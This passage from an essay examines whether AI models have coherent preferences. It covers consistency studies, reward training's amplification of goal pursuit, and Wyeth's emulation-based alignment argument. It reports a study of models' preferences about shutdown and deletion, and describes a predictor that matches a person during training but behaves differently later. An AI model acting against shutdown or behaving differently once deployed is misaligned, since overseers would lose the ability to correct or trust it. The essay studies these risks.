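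In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers a small improvement in public health over a new park, it should prefer a large improvement in public health over the park at least as strongly.

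When models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, but only 59.5% of the sequences of seven comparisons never went backwards. GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the larger GPT-5.4. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering helped.

This test is strict, because each comparison involved 20 trials and one trial going the wrong way could fail a sequence. Most failures seem to have been small dips in a rising trend. The models respond to what makes an outcome better but still contradict themselves, so they look more like Tversky's students than like machines answering at random.

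These models seem to have weaker preferences about choices that affect themselves. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, offered eight models trade-offs involving outcomes such as shutdown, deletion and leisure time. Only five of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off type showed what the researchers call meaningful preference coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

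A model that learned from many writers may also lack a single set of preferences. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes treating a language model as a diverse population whose values depend on the situation. If so, the prompt partly determines which member of that population answers. A brain emulation would start as one person, though it could also change its mind.

### What training by reward adds

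After training a model to imitate human records, developers usually also give it tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program, let it take many steps, and check the result. They then train the model so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. In a simple version, they keep only the successful attempts and train the model to imitate those.

Suppose a model has learned from human programmers two ways to fix a bug. It uses the usual way in 90% of attempts, and that works 20% of the time. It uses an unusual way in the other 10%, and that works 80% of the time.

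1. In 1,000 attempts, the usual way produces 900 × 0.2 = 180 successes and the unusual way 100 × 0.8 = 80.
2. The unusual way accounts for 80 of the 260 successes, so after training the model uses it 31% of the time.
3. After a second round it uses the unusual way 64% of the time, and after a third 88%.

More imitation of the programmers would have left the figure at 10%. After many rounds, the model may combine steps in ways no programmer has tried. If it must complete 200 steps before anyone checks the result, training also favours noticing mistakes and returning to the task after an interruption. The human records contain examples of persistence, but reward increases it because it works, so human data cannot account for all the goal pursuit of 2026 systems.

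The human data still matters because imitation supplies the model's first attempts at a task and its knowledge of what the task is for. Reward then changes how often the model uses them. If the model had never tried the unusual way, reward would have had no successes to reinforce.

Rewarding a model for a result doesn't guarantee that it wants that result, either. Like the overtrained rats, it might only be following a well-practised routine. Researchers could check by making the result pointless halfway through a task and seeing whether the model stops.

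The contribution of later training is hard to measure. Ajayi and colleagues tested GLM-4.5 before and after the training that follows imitation of text. Before it, only 10.1% of the model's sequences never went backwards, compared with 79.5% afterwards. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks that later training makes preferences more consistent, because they scored the earlier version by the exact probabilities it gave to each answer, so even a tiny dip could count as a failure. The earlier version's overall trend was about as smooth as the finished model's. Later training also usually includes more than rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewards.

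A model's preferences can also influence its work when nobody has asked for them. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that a language model's own values silently shape its answers. The researchers measured those values by asking the model to rate activities from 0 to 100 by its own preference, using several wordings. This influence is at most a mild form of unrequested goal pursuit, since a preference can bias many answers without any plan, but it is a reason not to assume that a model has only the goals its user gives it. The preferences could come from human writing, from later training or from both.

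### Wyeth's argument for building around an emulation

If an imitation can match a person's answers without sharing their goals, it may be a poor foundation for a powerful system meant to serve that person. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory of AI agents, calls an AI aligned with someone if it reliably acts on that person's values. He thinks it would be very difficult to build an aligned agent smarter than the person unless it had an emulation of them at its core, whether or not its builders intended this. He also finds it reasonably plausible that only an emulation could be perfectly aligned.

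Wyeth begins with the only example he finds convincing, a fast emulation of himself, which he expects would care about the original Wyeth and protect him. An AI that learns what a woman wants by watching her would, to serve her, have to predict what she would want in situations she has never faced. Wyeth thinks that human values are about as complicated as the mind that holds them, so the AI's model of her would have to keep improving until it was in effect an emulation. Values also refer to the person who has them. For example, Wyeth wants to solve mathematical problems himself for the next ten thousand years, and it wouldn't be enough for somebody else to solve them.

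Without a brain scanner, engineers would have to reach the emulation by imitation, and Wyeth sees a serious obstacle. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares an imitation model to an alien actress who predicts what a person will do. Predicting can be harder than being the person:

1. The woman, or an emulation of her, only has to choose between the taxi and the bus once.
2. A model that must state the probability of a taxi could run a simulation of her repeatedly. If the true figure is 0.8, about 100 runs would give an estimate with a typical error of 0.04.
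3. If the model has to predict what she does after something that happens in one run out of 1,000, it needs about 100,000 runs to get 100 relevant ones.

Training might therefore favour a clever predictor with its own methods over a simulation of her. Such a predictor could match her throughout training but behave differently later. Wyeth accepts this argument, though he doubts that the predictor would necessarily have long-term goals beyond predicting.

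Wyeth proposes making the prediction easier by giving the model recordings of the person's brain activity. If the recordings were too recent, the model could simply read off a decision she had already made, so engineers would use older and older recordings as training went on. He would also train the model from scratch rather than start with a large language model, which might already be smarter than the person. One commenter reports surprisingly good results from giving a language model a very long prompt about someone's life. Wyeth replies that this is unlikely to produce a copy that behaves like the person in new situations. The results from the economic games somewhat support his doubt.

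Another commenter objects that any powerful system with goals would want an accurate model of the people it dealt with, whether it meant to help or to cheat them. Wyeth answers that building a model of a person differs from putting it at the centre of one's decisions. That is a good reply, but it weakens his case, because if what matters is how the system uses its knowledge of a person, it isn't obvious that it needs a whole emulation. A good nurse can act on a patient's wishes by asking about them, and parents care for babies whose minds are very different from their own. Wyeth discusses parents, altruists and friends, and thinks none of them is fully aligned with the people they care about. But that supports only the claim about perfect alignment, and few people would require perfect alignment to trust a nurse with their care.

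Wei Dai's old suggestion of giving an AI precisely defined preferences also comes up in the comments. This would require a correct method for turning a person's vague and conflicting wishes into an orderly set of preferences. If such a method exists, a system other than an emulation might apply it, and some emulations might never work it out. Wyeth doubts that it exists, but says his plan doesn't depend on his being right, because some emulations could discover the method later if it does.

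Other commenters doubt that even a faithful emulation would be safe. One describes a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and a perfect copy of him would have the same defect. Wyeth would copy many people and rely on the decent ones to restrain the rest. Another commenter expects that a copy running much faster than its original would soon have different values. Wyeth replies that people usually endorse the ways they have changed. As the commenter points out, they judge those changes by their new values, so their approval is weak evidence that their earlier selves would have agreed.
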